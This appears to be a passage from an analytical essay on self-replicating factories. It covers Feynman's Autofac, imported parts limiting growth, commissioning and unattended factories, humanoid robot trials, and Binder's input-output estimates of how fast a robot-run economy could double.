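Readers with manufacturing experience raised several objections in the comments under Feynman's essay. One thought he had greatly underestimated the work involved in the starter pack. Feynman replied that he expected a large project lasting many years. He said the small share of non-steel parts had surprised him too, but he had scaled it from the American economy. He agreed that those parts were worth far more per kilogram. His method is doubtful, because the national figure includes the steel in bridges and office buildings. A shed full of motors, cameras and circuit boards probably needs a larger share of non-steel parts.

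Another objection was that a modern shop keeps wearing out carbide cutting tools, which the Autofac couldn't make. Feynman answered that machinists used to cut steel with hardened steel, and that the Autofac could soften a worn tool, recut its edge and harden it again. His critic pointed out that the high-speed steel he had in mind also contains uncommon metals. Feynman also suggested a neodymium alloy for the motor cores, but a commenter explained that this alloy is used for permanent magnets and that motor cores are made of thin, insulated sheets of a special electrical steel. Neither problem looks fatal, but each correction adds a material or a process to the list of what the factory needs.

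The critic of the cutting tools also argued that industry as a whole already reproduces itself, and that its engineers chose carbide tools and plastic housings because they were cheaper, so a small factory that goes back to older methods should make everything at a higher cost. Feynman answered a similar point by saying that he wanted simplicity to make copying faster, and that the machine only had to produce more value than it consumed. This reply is more convincing for an oracle's holder than for an ordinary business, since the holder might gladly pay more per machine to need fewer people.

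A reader asked whether an Autofac could make a drill bit as accurate as the one it was using. Feynman replied that between 1750 and 1840 toolmakers had worked out how to make precise tools with less precise ones, and that each Autofac would apply a little of the same technique. This is his best answer, because machine tools did improve that way. But skilled people did the work, so that history doesn't show that a robot could do it unaided.

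The plan for power also needed correcting. Feynman had written that a windmill's output rises with the fifth power of its height, which would strongly favour sharing one giant windmill among many Autofacs. A commenter calculated that the exponent is only about 2.4, so sharing a windmill would save much less than Feynman thought.

Several readers doubted that the AI models of 2024 could run a machine shop. That objection will weaken if the models keep improving, but better software won't remove a factory's need for tungsten or chips.

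### Why a small factory would import its chips

Chips are near the top of most lists of vitamin parts because the equipment that makes them is so much heavier than the chips. The engineer George Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, observed that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of machinery. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1. A lathe, by comparison, can make parts not much smaller than itself. Adding a chip plant to a factory therefore saves far less imported weight than adding a lathe, for each kilogram of new machinery that the factory must be able to copy.

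Freitas and Merkle report that the chip plant in NASA's design had an estimated mass of 7 tonnes. That was 7% of the mass of the lunar factory, but 140 times the mass of a 50-kilogram Autofac. An Autofac that had to copy such a plant as well as itself would spend almost all of its time on the plant. The estimate was also for the chips of 1980, which were much simpler than those that run a modern robot. One commenter on Feynman's essay suggested that old-fashioned chips and low-resolution cameras would be good enough if the machine worked slowly. This would make the chip plant simpler, but it still would not fit in an Autofac.

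A large population of factories could share one chip plant. Feynman makes the same point about steel, guessing that the smallest sensible batch of molten steel would be enough for 100 Autofacs. If each Autofac needed a fresh load every month, a mill pouring five batches a day could supply 15,000 of them. The system can therefore make a larger share of its own parts as it grows, and the holder can begin with a small factory that imports much of what it needs and add the bulky plants later. Until the chip plant is running, whoever makes the chips can stop the growth by refusing to sell them.

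### What imports do to growth

Suppose a 100-tonne factory makes 96% of its own mass, imports the other 4%, and doubles every year. For the first copy, the holder needs to import only 4 tonnes, a twenty-fifth of the mass of a complete factory, which a few lorries could deliver. But the imports double each year along with the number of factories. In the tenth year, 512 factories build 512 more, which requires 2,048 tonnes of imports.

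Now suppose that the suppliers can send only 400 tonnes a year, enough for 100 copies. For seven years this makes no difference, and the stock grows to 128 factories. In the eighth year those factories could build 128 more, but the imports run out after 100. From then on the stock grows by 100 a year. After ten years there are 428 factories, compared with 1,024 if doubling had continued. After twenty there are 1,428, compared with more than a million.

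The holder could put off this moment by stockpiling. If the suppliers sent their full 400 tonnes every year from the start and the holder stored what was left over, it would have enough for nine doublings and nearly all of a tenth. After that, it could again add only 100 factories a year.

Better closure raises the limit but does not remove it. If the factory imported 0.4% of its mass instead of 4%, the same deliveries would be enough for 1,000 copies a year. This tenfold cut in imports per copy would probably be very expensive, since the last few per cent are the hardest to make. It would allow only a little over three more doublings before growth became linear again.

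The imported parts also wear out. If they last ten years, 1,000 factories need 100 sets of replacements every year. That uses up the whole 400 tonnes, so growth stops.

Feynman's own plan has this problem at a larger scale. He imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic three years after the first one starts. At a kilogram each, their starter packs would weigh a million tonnes. Because the stock doubles every five weeks, half the packs would have to arrive in the last five weeks. He recognises that the packs must become much cheaper, but the plan also requires pack makers to expand production a thousandfold every year.

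Partial closure saves the holder a great deal of labour at first, when a few tonnes of bought parts are enough for each doubling. Once the factories need more parts than suppliers can deliver, their number can grow only as fast as the suppliers' output, which still depends on human workers.

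## What must people still do before the first factory runs without them?

A factory that can make all its own parts may still need people to work its machines. Freitas and Merkle say such a factory lacks only process control closure. Their closest example is an assembly plant that the company Science Network designed for developing countries. The company said the plant could make more than 700 kinds of small factory in shipping containers, including ones for machine tools, ball bearings and generators. Freitas and Merkle thought it might even make a second assembly plant, though with human operators throughout.

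The holder of an oracle wants to do without operators as well. But people must first turn the oracle's design into a working plant, and much of the difficulty begins after construction ends.

### From drawings to full output

One small part of the design might be a cell where a robot arm loads iron castings into a milling machine, which cuts them into gear housings.

Somebody has to order the arm, the machine and the castings, and notice if the supplier sends a newer model with its bolt holes in different places. Governments license exports of the most precise machine tools, so a large order may attract attention. The holder may also have to wait for delivery. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects that if AI could do all the thinking in industry, investors would bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, and factories might hire more people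 while the boom lasted. A holder whose rivals also had capable AI would have to bid against them.

The milling machine needs a floor that won't sink or shake. The oracle can calculate how thick the floor must be, but only after somebody has drilled into the ground and reported what is there. Fitters then put the machine in place, level it to within a few hundredths of a millimetre per metre, and connect the power, coolant and compressed air. Part of their skill is knowing how a levelling screw feels when the machine's weight is resting properly on it.

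Commissioning is the work of getting installed equipment to do its job. Engineers check that every cable reaches the right terminal, run each machine empty, run it with real material, and finally run all the machines together. In the process they discover differences between the plant and the drawings, such as castings that are slightly too big, coolant that splashes the camera, and a gripper that slips on oily iron.

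ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel-hub bearings, put humanoid robots to work loading parts. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, the robots' hands couldn't hold the parts steadily at first. Fixing this took about 15,000 practice grasps, with repeated changes to the grip force and the software. Robots can succeed more than 95% of the time in a laboratory, but oil stains, changing light and people walking past make a workshop harder.

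Finding a fault usually starts with a measurement, which the oracle can't take. Assembly Magazine describes how BMW, while launching a car plant, used a system that gauged many points on every car body as it came down the line. Taking one body to a separate measuring machine could take several hours, during which the line went on making faulty ones. Gauging every body cut some fault-finding from hours to minutes. An oracle could analyse such data well, and with enough sensors it would need fewer reports from people. But people have to fit and calibrate the sensors and know what is worth measuring. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report on humanoid robots in factories, describes veteran workers in chemical plants who can tell from a machine's noise or vibration what is happening inside it. That knowledge may never have been written down.

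The last step is raising output to the planned rate, and one bad station holds back all the others. In spring 2018 Tesla was making about 2,270 Model 3 cars a week and aiming for 5,000. Tesla (2018) told shareholders that it would stop production for about ten days that quarter to clear bottlenecks, and that output during such a launch had been hard to predict. On the *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), chief executive Elon Musk said that the time to make a battery pack had fallen from seven hours to under 70 minutes in three weeks. He credited simpler production lines, design changes, and ideas from employees at every level.

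An oracle could shorten all this. Musk and his head of engineering said on the same call that many of their gains had come from software, which an oracle can write. An oracle could also test a layout in simulation. According to Vesti.bg's *Ерата на машините*, the Chinese robot maker UBTECH built a full virtual copy of its new factory, which made commissioning on site much cheaper.

The better people understand a process, the more trials simulation can replace. Engineers have measured steel and cast iron for more than a century, so a careful design for the milling cell might need few corrections, though nanomachines are a harder case. Gripping is less predictable. City News Service reports that a robot's control model scores only 30 to 60 with simulated data alone and about 80 after practice at a training site, and that only data from the production line raise its success rate above 98%. The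 scale is vague, but the figures fit what happened at ZhaoFeng. Even a very good oracle would probably need several rounds of questions, repairs and new measurements, and people would carry out every round.

### What would run the machines?

Once the plant works, the control software that came with the oracle's design has to run it from second to second.

Factories usually use fixed automation, which repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. Binder observes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so every motion had to be programmed in advance, which made them very expensive to use. In the milling cell, a fixed program sends the arm to where the next casting should be. If the casting has slid a few centimetres to one side, the gripper misses it.

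A programmer can prepare for problems like that one. At FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, where the Japanese company machines parts for its robots, cameras find each part before a robot picks it up. If a camera fails to find one, the system tries again instead of stopping. But no programmer can list everything that might go wrong, and the usual last resort is to stop production. *Japan builds factory with no workers*, a 1981 newspaper report about a plant belonging to the machine-tool maker Yamazaki, says that robots tried to fix faults during the night and the computer shut down the line if they couldn't.

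Small faults add up in a large plant. Suppose a factory has 1,000 stations, and each jams once a month in a way that its program can't clear. A station somewhere in the factory would jam about every 43 minutes. A few technicians could easily keep up. With nobody there, a line in which each station feeds the next would run for less than an hour on average before stopping. Making every station ten times as reliable would extend that to about seven hours.

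Designers can add spare stations and stores of half-finished parts so that one jam doesn't stop everything. But to run for months without people, the factory also needs a controller that can examine an unfamiliar jam, work out the cause and choose what to do. AI controllers are meant to do this using cameras and other sensors. Binder argues that control is the only thing missing, because remote manipulators did skilled work once a competent person was steering them. People have used them to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and more recently to build underwater structures and perform surgery. The argument is persuasive about what machines can do, but less so about speed and cost, since Binder adds that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present.

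A self-replicating factory also needs AI controllers to commission its copies. People debug the first factory, but if they also have to debug every copy, their labour still limits how fast the factories multiply. Freitas and Merkle point out that even highly automated assembly lines aren't created automatically, since engineers develop and debug most robotic assembly for one particular product. A copy would be easier to commission than the original because the program and most of the settings would carry over, but the ground would be different, the machines would differ slightly from the ones they were copied from, and some connections would be wrong. Fixed automation can run a line once somebody has debugged it, but debugging a new line takes the same seeing and deciding as clearing an unfamiliar jam.

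A holder who asks for a factory that needs no staff is usually asking for an AI system that acts in the world, even if the question doesn't mention one. As a compromise, fixed programs could do the routine work while a small staff described each unfamiliar fault to the oracle and carried out its advice. The oracle would still only answer questions, but the factory and every copy of it would each need their own staff. If the holder saved labour by connecting the oracle's answers directly to the machines, the oracle would become a system that acts in the world. Whether any of these controllers would obey the holder is a separate problem.

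### Unattended factories so far

People have been building factories to run unattended since around 1980. The trade calls them lights-out or dark factories, because machines don't need lighting.

Fanuc, a maker of robots and machine-tool controls, opened the most famous of these factories in January 1981. Freitas and Merkle describe a $38 million plant near Mount Fuji where robots made other robots, with nobody there for one or two of the three daily shifts. Fanuc expected 100 supervisory staff to produce about $70 million of goods in the first year, and 200 people to produce $300 million a year after five years. This was less than a tenth of the workforce that an ordinary machine factory would have needed for the same output.

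The plant wasn't profitable, and Fanuc eventually shut it. In 1998 the company tried again with a plant where a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a three-dimensional vision sensor to see and six force sensors to correct position errors. Freitas and Merkle call these robots self-replicating "given parts", but a self-replicating factory would also have to make the parts, which is most of the work.

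People still work in Fanuc's factories, though reports since then can make them sound emptier than they are. A press account quoted by BLDGBLOG (2010) mentions four people on a floor the size of a football field, and an article reposted by Hot Air (2017) says the robots stop only when the storage space is full. FANUC says its machining can run without people for long periods, including nights and weekends, but at the factory for its wire-cutting machines, workers and robots assemble heavy parts together. Industrial Automation India, in an enthusiastic account, says some Fanuc lines run by themselves for weeks, but that people are still in charge of system design, programming, preventive maintenance and supervision.

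In practice, "unattended" means that nobody is present between visits. Freitas and Merkle mention a machine shop in Leicester where an operator set up the machines at six in the evening, checked them at nine, and left them until seven the next morning. *Direct input and output system*, a paper about Fanuc's equipment for moving materials, describes a system meant to run for 720 hours, or 30 days. Somebody still has to prepare that longer run and deal with whatever has worn out by the end of it.

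The people who remain in a highly automated plant mostly look after machines. An older article by Reliable Plant counts 106 maintenance technicians for 477 robots in the body shop of BMW's factory at Spartanburg, South Carolina, or one technician for every four or five robots. Software can warn technicians of faults before they stop the line. Autocar Pro's *A1-driven predictive maintenance helps BMW Regensburg plant function optimally* reports that such software prevents at least 500 minutes of stoppages a year in vehicle assembly at one German plant. A car leaves the line there every 57 seconds, so that is enough time to make more than 500 cars. But BMW's engineers say that the software can't predict every fault, and technicians still make the repairs.

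Tesla found in 2018 that it had automated the wrong jobs. Its battery packs had a fibreglass mat on top, and it had built a machine with a vision system to pick up the mat and glue it down. The machine often failed to pick up the mat or misplaced it, which kept stopping the line. When engineers tested a car without the mat, they heard no difference, so they removed the mat. Musk said on the earnings call that the maintenance engineers who kept such a machine running day and night cost far more than people placing the mats by hand would have.

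Tesla told shareholders that it had added "too much automation too quickly". It put people back into parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of final assembly, and called the change temporary. The welding of car bodies stayed almost entirely automated and was already fast enough for more than 3,000 cars a week. Welding robots handle stiff parts that arrive in the same position every time, whereas the fibreglass mat that went on the battery pack was soft and hard to grip. A self-replicating factory would also have plenty of soft and awkward parts, such as cables, hoses and seals. Freitas and Merkle noted in 2004 that people still did most of the work of routing wires and fitting sensors.

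### What humanoid robots do in factories

Robots with AI controllers might take over these jobs, and several companies now use human-shaped ones. HuffPost Greece's *Μέσα στα εργοστάσια όπου κατασκευάζονται ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ* cites an estimate that China made about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, while more than two million conventional industrial robots were already in use there.

The best-known trial took place at BMW's Spartanburg plant. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two of Figure AI's Figure 02 robots spent eleven months loading sheet-metal parts into a welding machine. They ran for 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. BMW set them targets for speed, accuracy and how often people had to intervene. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* calculates a pace of about one part every 50 seconds and notes that carmakers publish almost no comparisons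 with people doing the same job. The successor, Figure 03, sorts parts onto trolleys in the order assembly workers will need them, according to TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* (2026). According to Clubic's *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles*, the plant's head of logistics told reporters in June 2026 that the robots were still slower than people but improving quickly.

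Chinese firms have published more comparisons, some of which appear in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Most of the numbers below come from companies that make or use the robots, and nobody independent seems to have checked them.

| Robot | Job | Robot's pace | Worker's pace | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | Loading sheet metal for welding | About 50 seconds a part | Not given | Centrum.cz, from BMW's totals |
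| Kuavo | Loading bearing parts | 35–40 seconds | About 15 seconds | City News Service |
| Aitu prototype | Laying out fabric for sewing | 20–30% of a worker's | – | 潮新闻, quoting the maker |
| G2 | Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | 12.9 seconds at best | About 18 seconds | Xinhua |

The G2 is the only one faster than a worker, and that figure compares its best time with a typical one. Its maker also says that it once did 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Even if that is true, a robot that made a mistake every 760 tasks on average, or roughly every two hours and forty minutes, would have about a one in twenty chance of such a run. A single good shift is therefore weak evidence that the robot could be left alone for a month.

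Robots with a high success rate can still leave people many mistakes to correct. City News Service reports a rate above 98% for the Kuavo robots. If a product needed 100 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, only about 13% of the products would be finished without a mistake.

All four robots pick up or work on familiar objects at one station. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that the robots do single processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people. 潮新闻 reports that humanoids at a Zeekr car factory went back to the laboratory for more debugging after training on the job. It also quotes an engineering professor who says that even tightening a screw is still hard for robots, because threads can run either way and an experienced mechanic adjusts his angle by hand when a nut isn't quite standard. A commentator in City News Service expects humanoids to need at least eight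 more years before they take on wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car production, but AI software has been improving so fast that such forecasts could be wrong.

UBTECH's new factory comes closest to the idea of robots building robots. Vesti.bg reports that it finishes a humanoid every ten minutes and can make more than 10,000 a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year of single day shifts, so the factory could reach that output without running at night. Humanoids work there, but alongside people, and their tasks are unpacking, stacking, loading and carrying components.

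### Coached workers instead

A holder who can't yet get capable robots could have an AI system coach human workers instead. Forethought estimates that this would bring a tenfold gain, a figure it reached by multiplying 2 by 3 by 2 and rounding down.

The estimated doubling of output from better individual work is based partly on studies of mostly manual jobs. In one, a worker one standard deviation above average produced 1.2 times the average. Extrapolating to three standard deviations gives 1.6 times, and a similar study gives 1.9. Only about one worker in 740 is that good. A coach can teach an average worker the methods such people use, but not the strength and dexterity that also contribute to their output. Forethought rounds up to two because AI might find methods that no worker uses today.

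Forethought bases the tripling on productivity differences between firms. Raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations multiplies it by 1.7 to 3.7, depending on the study. Forethought stops at two standard deviations because better planning can't quickly replace a firm's old equipment. But productive firms may also have better workers to begin with, in which case multiplying the gain from better workers by the gain from better-run firms counts part of the gain twice. A steelworks that already runs day and night also has less to gain than a badly organised workshop.

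The final doubling, from office workers moving into manual jobs, could happen across an economy, but it helps only a holder who hires those workers and buys them tools. Without it, the studies imply a gain of between 2.7 times (1.6 × 1.7) and 7 times (1.9 × 3.7). For a holder with a fixed payroll, about fivefold is a more sensible guess than tenfold, and even that assumes coaching works.

A fivefold increase in output would be enough for many projects. Consider again the thousand workers who each built one machine a year. With coaching, they would build 20,000 machines in four years, while a seed factory that took five years to build would still be unfinished. If the holder wanted two million machines, the coached workers would need 400 years. The factory, starting from one machine and doubling every year, would need 26, including the five years of construction. Coaching therefore suits a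 holder with a limited aim. The replicating factory makes sense for someone who wants far more than any available workforce could produce, who has few workers, or who doesn't trust them, though a distrustful holder would still have to trust the people who built the seed.

Coaching could also help build the seed factory, since fitters and electricians would make fewer mistakes with an expert watching, although it wouldn't speed up deliveries. And it could help with the shortage of data for robot controllers. City News Service reports that training a general-purpose model for robots typically takes tens of millions of hours of data from real machines, and that only about 500,000 hours are available worldwide. Ten thousand workers with cameras would record 20 million hours in a year. Video of people can't fully replace data from robots, because it doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing, but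 some of the workers could steer robots remotely and record data from those as well.

The workers would then be training their own replacements, and might refuse once they realised it. Clubic reports that Hyundai workers in South Korea went on strike in July 2026 to demand a say in how the company uses robots.

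## How fast could self-replicating industry grow with known production methods?

If AI controllers could run factories and commission new ones without workers, the stock of factories would grow only as fast as machines could make more machines. The doubling times of the lunar factory, the desert robots and the Autofac were their designers' assumptions and estimates. World industry offers better evidence, because it already makes all its own machines and governments publish detailed figures on what each industry uses. From those figures, researchers can calculate how fast industry could reproduce itself if robots replaced the workers and everything else stayed the same.

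### How much machinery it takes to make machinery

An input-output table shows how much each industry buys from every other. A steelworks buys ore, coal and electricity, a machine builder buys steel and electronics, and a construction firm buys concrete, steel and machinery. Statisticians measure these purchases in dollars because millions of products are too many to track in tonnes and kilowatt-hours.

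As well as a table of purchases, calculating a growth rate requires a table of how much equipment each industry must own for every unit it produces in a year. A machine builder uses up steel but keeps its lathes for years, and it needs more of both to expand.

Each industry's output can go to other industries, to replacing worn-out equipment, to new equipment, to households or abroad. To find the fastest possible growth, assume that households and foreigners get nothing and that every industry grows at the same rate. The outputs then satisfy

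(I − A − D)*x* = *g*B*x*

where

- *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output;
- A gives the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the steel in a car;
- D gives the equipment that each industry must replace every year because of wear, per unit of output;
- B gives the stock of equipment that each industry must own per unit of yearly output;
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged, so that I*x* is just total output;
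- *g* is the growth rate.

The left side is what remains of each product after industry has met its running needs and replaced worn equipment. The right side is the new equipment all the industries need to grow at rate *g*. The largest *g* that satisfies the equation is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Von Neumann's paper on the subject appeared in English in 1945, a few years before his lectures on self-copying machines.

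A made-up economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. Ignore wear, and suppose that production needs the following:

| To produce each year | Machines used up | Energy used up | Machines that must be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| One unit of energy | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Suppose the economy makes 300 machines and 100 units of energy a year. Making the machines takes 90 units of energy, and making the energy takes the other 10. The machine industry uses up 30 machines a year and the energy industry uses up 5, which leaves 265 to add to the stock. The machine industry needs 180 machines in place and the energy industry needs 150, for a total stock of 330. The growth rate is therefore 265/330, or about 0.80 a year.

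The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate, which here gives 0.86 years, or just over ten months. The stock more than doubles in a year, although the growth rate is below 1, because each new machine starts making others as soon as it is finished.

Making goods in the wrong proportions slows growth. If the same economy made 200 units of energy instead of 100, it would waste 90 of them and use another 150 machines in power stations. Its growth rate would drop to 0.54, and it would double in 15 months. Wear also slows growth. If a tenth of the machines wore out every year, the original economy would grow at 0.70 and double in about a year.

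A computer does the same for hundreds of industries, finding the highest growth rate and the proportions that sustain it. Measuring everything in dollars does not in itself distort the result, because if steel doubled in price, it would count for twice as much everywhere in the tables without changing the growth rate.

### Binder's calculation from American data

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder combined the government's 2017 tables for 398 industries with official estimates of each industry's buildings and equipment, how fast they wear out, and how many hours a week plants run. Private industry's buildings and equipment were worth about $27 trillion, or about $34 trillion including the roads, water systems and public power stations that industry relies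 on.

The data on equipment are less detailed than the data on purchases. The government reports equipment for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gave each of the 398 industries the figure for its broad industry. A maker of industrial moulds and a maker of turbines therefore count as needing the same amount of equipment per dollar of output.

Binder then replaced the workers with robots and servers. A $30,000 robot body working nearly all the time does the physical work of about four full-time employees. A data-centre server, costing $425,000 including its share of the building and power supply, does the mental work of about 130. The figure of 130 depends on how much computing would match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of ten thousand. Robot makers and data centres become two extra industries, which also need machines and materials.

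| How much plants run | Labour costs nothing | Robots and computing at Binder's central costs | Ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as when surveyed | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Round the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| Every hour of the week, with no stoppages | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

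The table gives growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets. Running plants for longer raises the growth rate because the same output needs fewer machines. The last row is a theoretical maximum, since furnaces have to cool and cutting tools wear out. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. These figures assume that equipment wears out at the same rate however much it is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 in the middle row and 0.09 in the last.

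The cost of robots matters less than one might expect, because robots would be a small part of what the economy would have to build. At the central costs, robot making would account for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction would account for nearly 20%, compared with less than 5% today, and machinery for 17%, compared with about 1%. Today's economy makes far too few machines and too many consumer services to grow at this rate straight away, and shifting production would take years.

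Even $30,000 may be too low a price to assume for a robot. Humanoid robots now cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though Tesla hopes to sell its Optimus for less than $20,000. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on factory design, describes a robot hand that costs €110,000 by itself. In the last column of the table, robot prices are close to today's and computing is ten times as expensive, yet the economy still doubles in 18 months with plants running round the clock.

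The same essay points out that humanoids are a poor choice for mass production, where simpler machines already perform most of the repeated motions. This helps Binder's case, since Binder uses humanoids as a costly stand-in for the machines that would do the work. The robots' ability is a bigger concern than their price. The Kuavo robots that load parts for bearings take more than twice as long as a worker, which affects the calculation as much as more than doubling their price would, and the calculation can't account for jobs that robots can't do at all.

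Other rich countries could also grow quickly. Binder calculated rates for 18 of them, assuming free labour and using a coarser set of tables covering 45 industries. The rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, or doubling times of about 21 and 12 months, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data were unreliable. The coarse tables gave 0.54 for the United States instead of 0.61, probably because they average industries that need very different amounts of equipment.

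Binder's rate is also meant to apply to an economy built from scratch, which is closer to what an oracle's holder has in mind. But the tables describe normal-sized blast furnaces and power stations, which a small seed factory couldn't contain.

### Mines and power stations

Rapid growth would use up the best ores. Mined copper ore was about 2% metal in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Halving the grade means processing twice as much rock for the same copper. Binder estimates that doubling the size of the economy would lower the grade to about 0.37% and require 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as today. Growing the economy to ten times its present size would lower the grade to about 0.15% and require 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne.

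In rock containing less than about 0.1% copper, the metal no longer forms separate grains that a mill can extract. Its atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Long before ores became that poor, manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most wiring and many motors, though these would be somewhat bulkier. Iron, which matters most to a machine-building economy, is hardly a problem, since even the worst ores in use are about half as rich as the best. Binder calculates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 in total.

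Oil is a much tighter limit. The world has extracted about half of its recoverable oil, and about 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second stock of capital as large as the present one would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Building five times the present stock would take more oil than remains. A holder starting from one factory would be many doublings away from such a shortage, but would have another reason to avoid oil, which is that using it would mean depending on people to sell it.

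Switching everything to electricity slows growth because low-carbon power plants need more equipment for each unit of energy they deliver. With plants running round the clock and the power equipment at the costs expected for 2030, Binder's growth rates are:

| Source of energy | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as hard to extract | 0.58 | 14 months |
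| Solar panels without batteries | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Solar panels with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |

Solar panels can't power a factory through the night without batteries, or with only four hours of storage. A solar-powered factory would have to buy more batteries, which would slow its growth further, or stop at night and lose most of the benefit of round-the-clock work. Nuclear power avoids this problem, but few holders could get reactors and fuel without a government's consent.

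### Waiting for new equipment to start

We have so far ignored the construction lag, which is the time between committing materials to new equipment and that equipment producing anything. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took 168 days to build, and most factories take one or two years.

Binder notes that the average lag is only about half the construction time, because builders don't use all the materials on the first day. If a factory takes six months to build, the steel in its foundations is installed six months before production starts, but the last machine is installed just before it starts.

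An economy with a single industry shows what the lag does. Let *k* be the amount of new capital that each unit of working capital makes in a year, and let τ be the lag in years. The growth rate is then

*g* = *k* · exp(−*g*τ)

Equipment starting work today is made from materials that the economy produced τ years ago, when its stock was smaller. If the stock grows at rate *g*, it was then exp(−*g*τ) times its present size, so today's additions are smaller by the same factor than they would be without the delay.

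Since *g* is on both sides of the equation, the simplest way to solve it is to guess a value and check it. If *k* is 0.8 and the lag is six months, a guess of *g* = 0.59 implies that the stock six months ago was exp(−0.295), or about 0.74, of its present size. Multiplying 0.74 by 0.8 gives 0.59, which matches the guess.

| Capital made per unit of capital each year (*k*) | Doubling time with no lag | With a three-month lag | With a six-month lag |
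|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.4 months | 12.3 months | 14.0 months |
| 8 | 1.0 month | 2.4 months | 3.5 months |

At *k* = 0.8, a six-month lag adds less than four months to the doubling time. The same lag cuts growth by a larger fraction when machines are more productive, so raising *k* tenfold, from 0.8 to 8, raises *g* only about fourfold, from 0.59 to 2.4. At *k* = 8, halving the lag speeds up growth about as much as doubling the machines' output.

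A one-month doubling time would be very hard to reach with full-sized buildings. If each batch of equipment had to wait six months to start, the stock would meanwhile double six times, growing 64-fold. To keep up, the machines would have to make more than 500 times their own value every year. Small machines that need no foundations have a clear advantage. Feynman's estimate of five weeks for the Autofac also relies on small machines working faster, an effect that tables of existing industry can't show.

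In the full calculation for 398 industries, Binder used average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The following table adds each complication in turn.

| What the calculation includes | Round the clock, with normal stoppages | Every hour, with no stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels needing twice the equipment | 0.70 | 1.20 |
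| Construction lags | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Households consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before any consumption, the economy would double in 14 months with normal stoppages, or nine months without any. Binder intends the doubled equipment for mining and fossil fuels to also cover the switch to renewable power. That looks too optimistic, because the resulting rate of 0.70 is well above the 0.45 calculated for solar power with batteries and the 0.50 for nuclear. With a lag of three and a half months, a rough average for buildings and equipment, the simple lag formula reduces those two rates to about 0.40 and 0.44. An all-electric economy would then need 19 to 21 months to double.

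The last row comes from a standard economic model of how much people choose to save. It matters for a country, whose citizens would want to enjoy some of the new wealth. A private factory holder would have no citizens to satisfy and could reinvest everything until they needed the output. Competition would also push countries to reinvest more. In Binder's example, two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years.

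### Methods suited to cheap labour

All these figures assume that robots would work exactly as people do now, though a factory without people would have little reason to run that way. In the third part of the series, Binder asks how much faster industry could grow if its managers switched to other methods that are already known. The central estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The gain comes from several sources, some much better supported than others.

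The most certain gain comes from leaving out whatever exists only for human workers. A mining company without employees needs no head office, payroll department or canteen, and its trucks need no cabs. Leaving out office buildings saves the most. Omitting all of this and matching the fastest construction times already achieved gives a growth rate of 0.88, or a doubling time of about nine months.

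Better management would bring a smaller gain. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant in the top tenth gets at least 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Much of this gap reflects prices, location or errors in the data. Binder attributes about a third of the gap to things an AI system could improve, such as management and the use of software, and assumes that half of this improvement would save labour. Robot labour would already be cheap by then, so only the other half would speed up growth much.

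Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billionfold during the life of a machine that lasts 30 years. An old machine is then a negligible part of the total, so little would be lost by building it with less steel and letting it wear out sooner. Foundations must still carry their loads, and furnace linings must still withstand the heat. It is uncertain how far durability and cost could be reduced. For the more ambitious version of this estimate, Binder used limits for each type of equipment that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had judged plausible. Those limits were not based on measurements.

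The last source of gain is using more labour and less machinery. Today's factories save labour because wages are high. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do the same work for about 8% of the wage, which would make it cheaper to use more robot workers and fewer specialised machines. Economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, and Binder extended those measurements to a fall of more than 90%, which is far beyond the evidence. Combining all four changes gives a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41, or a doubling time of about six months.

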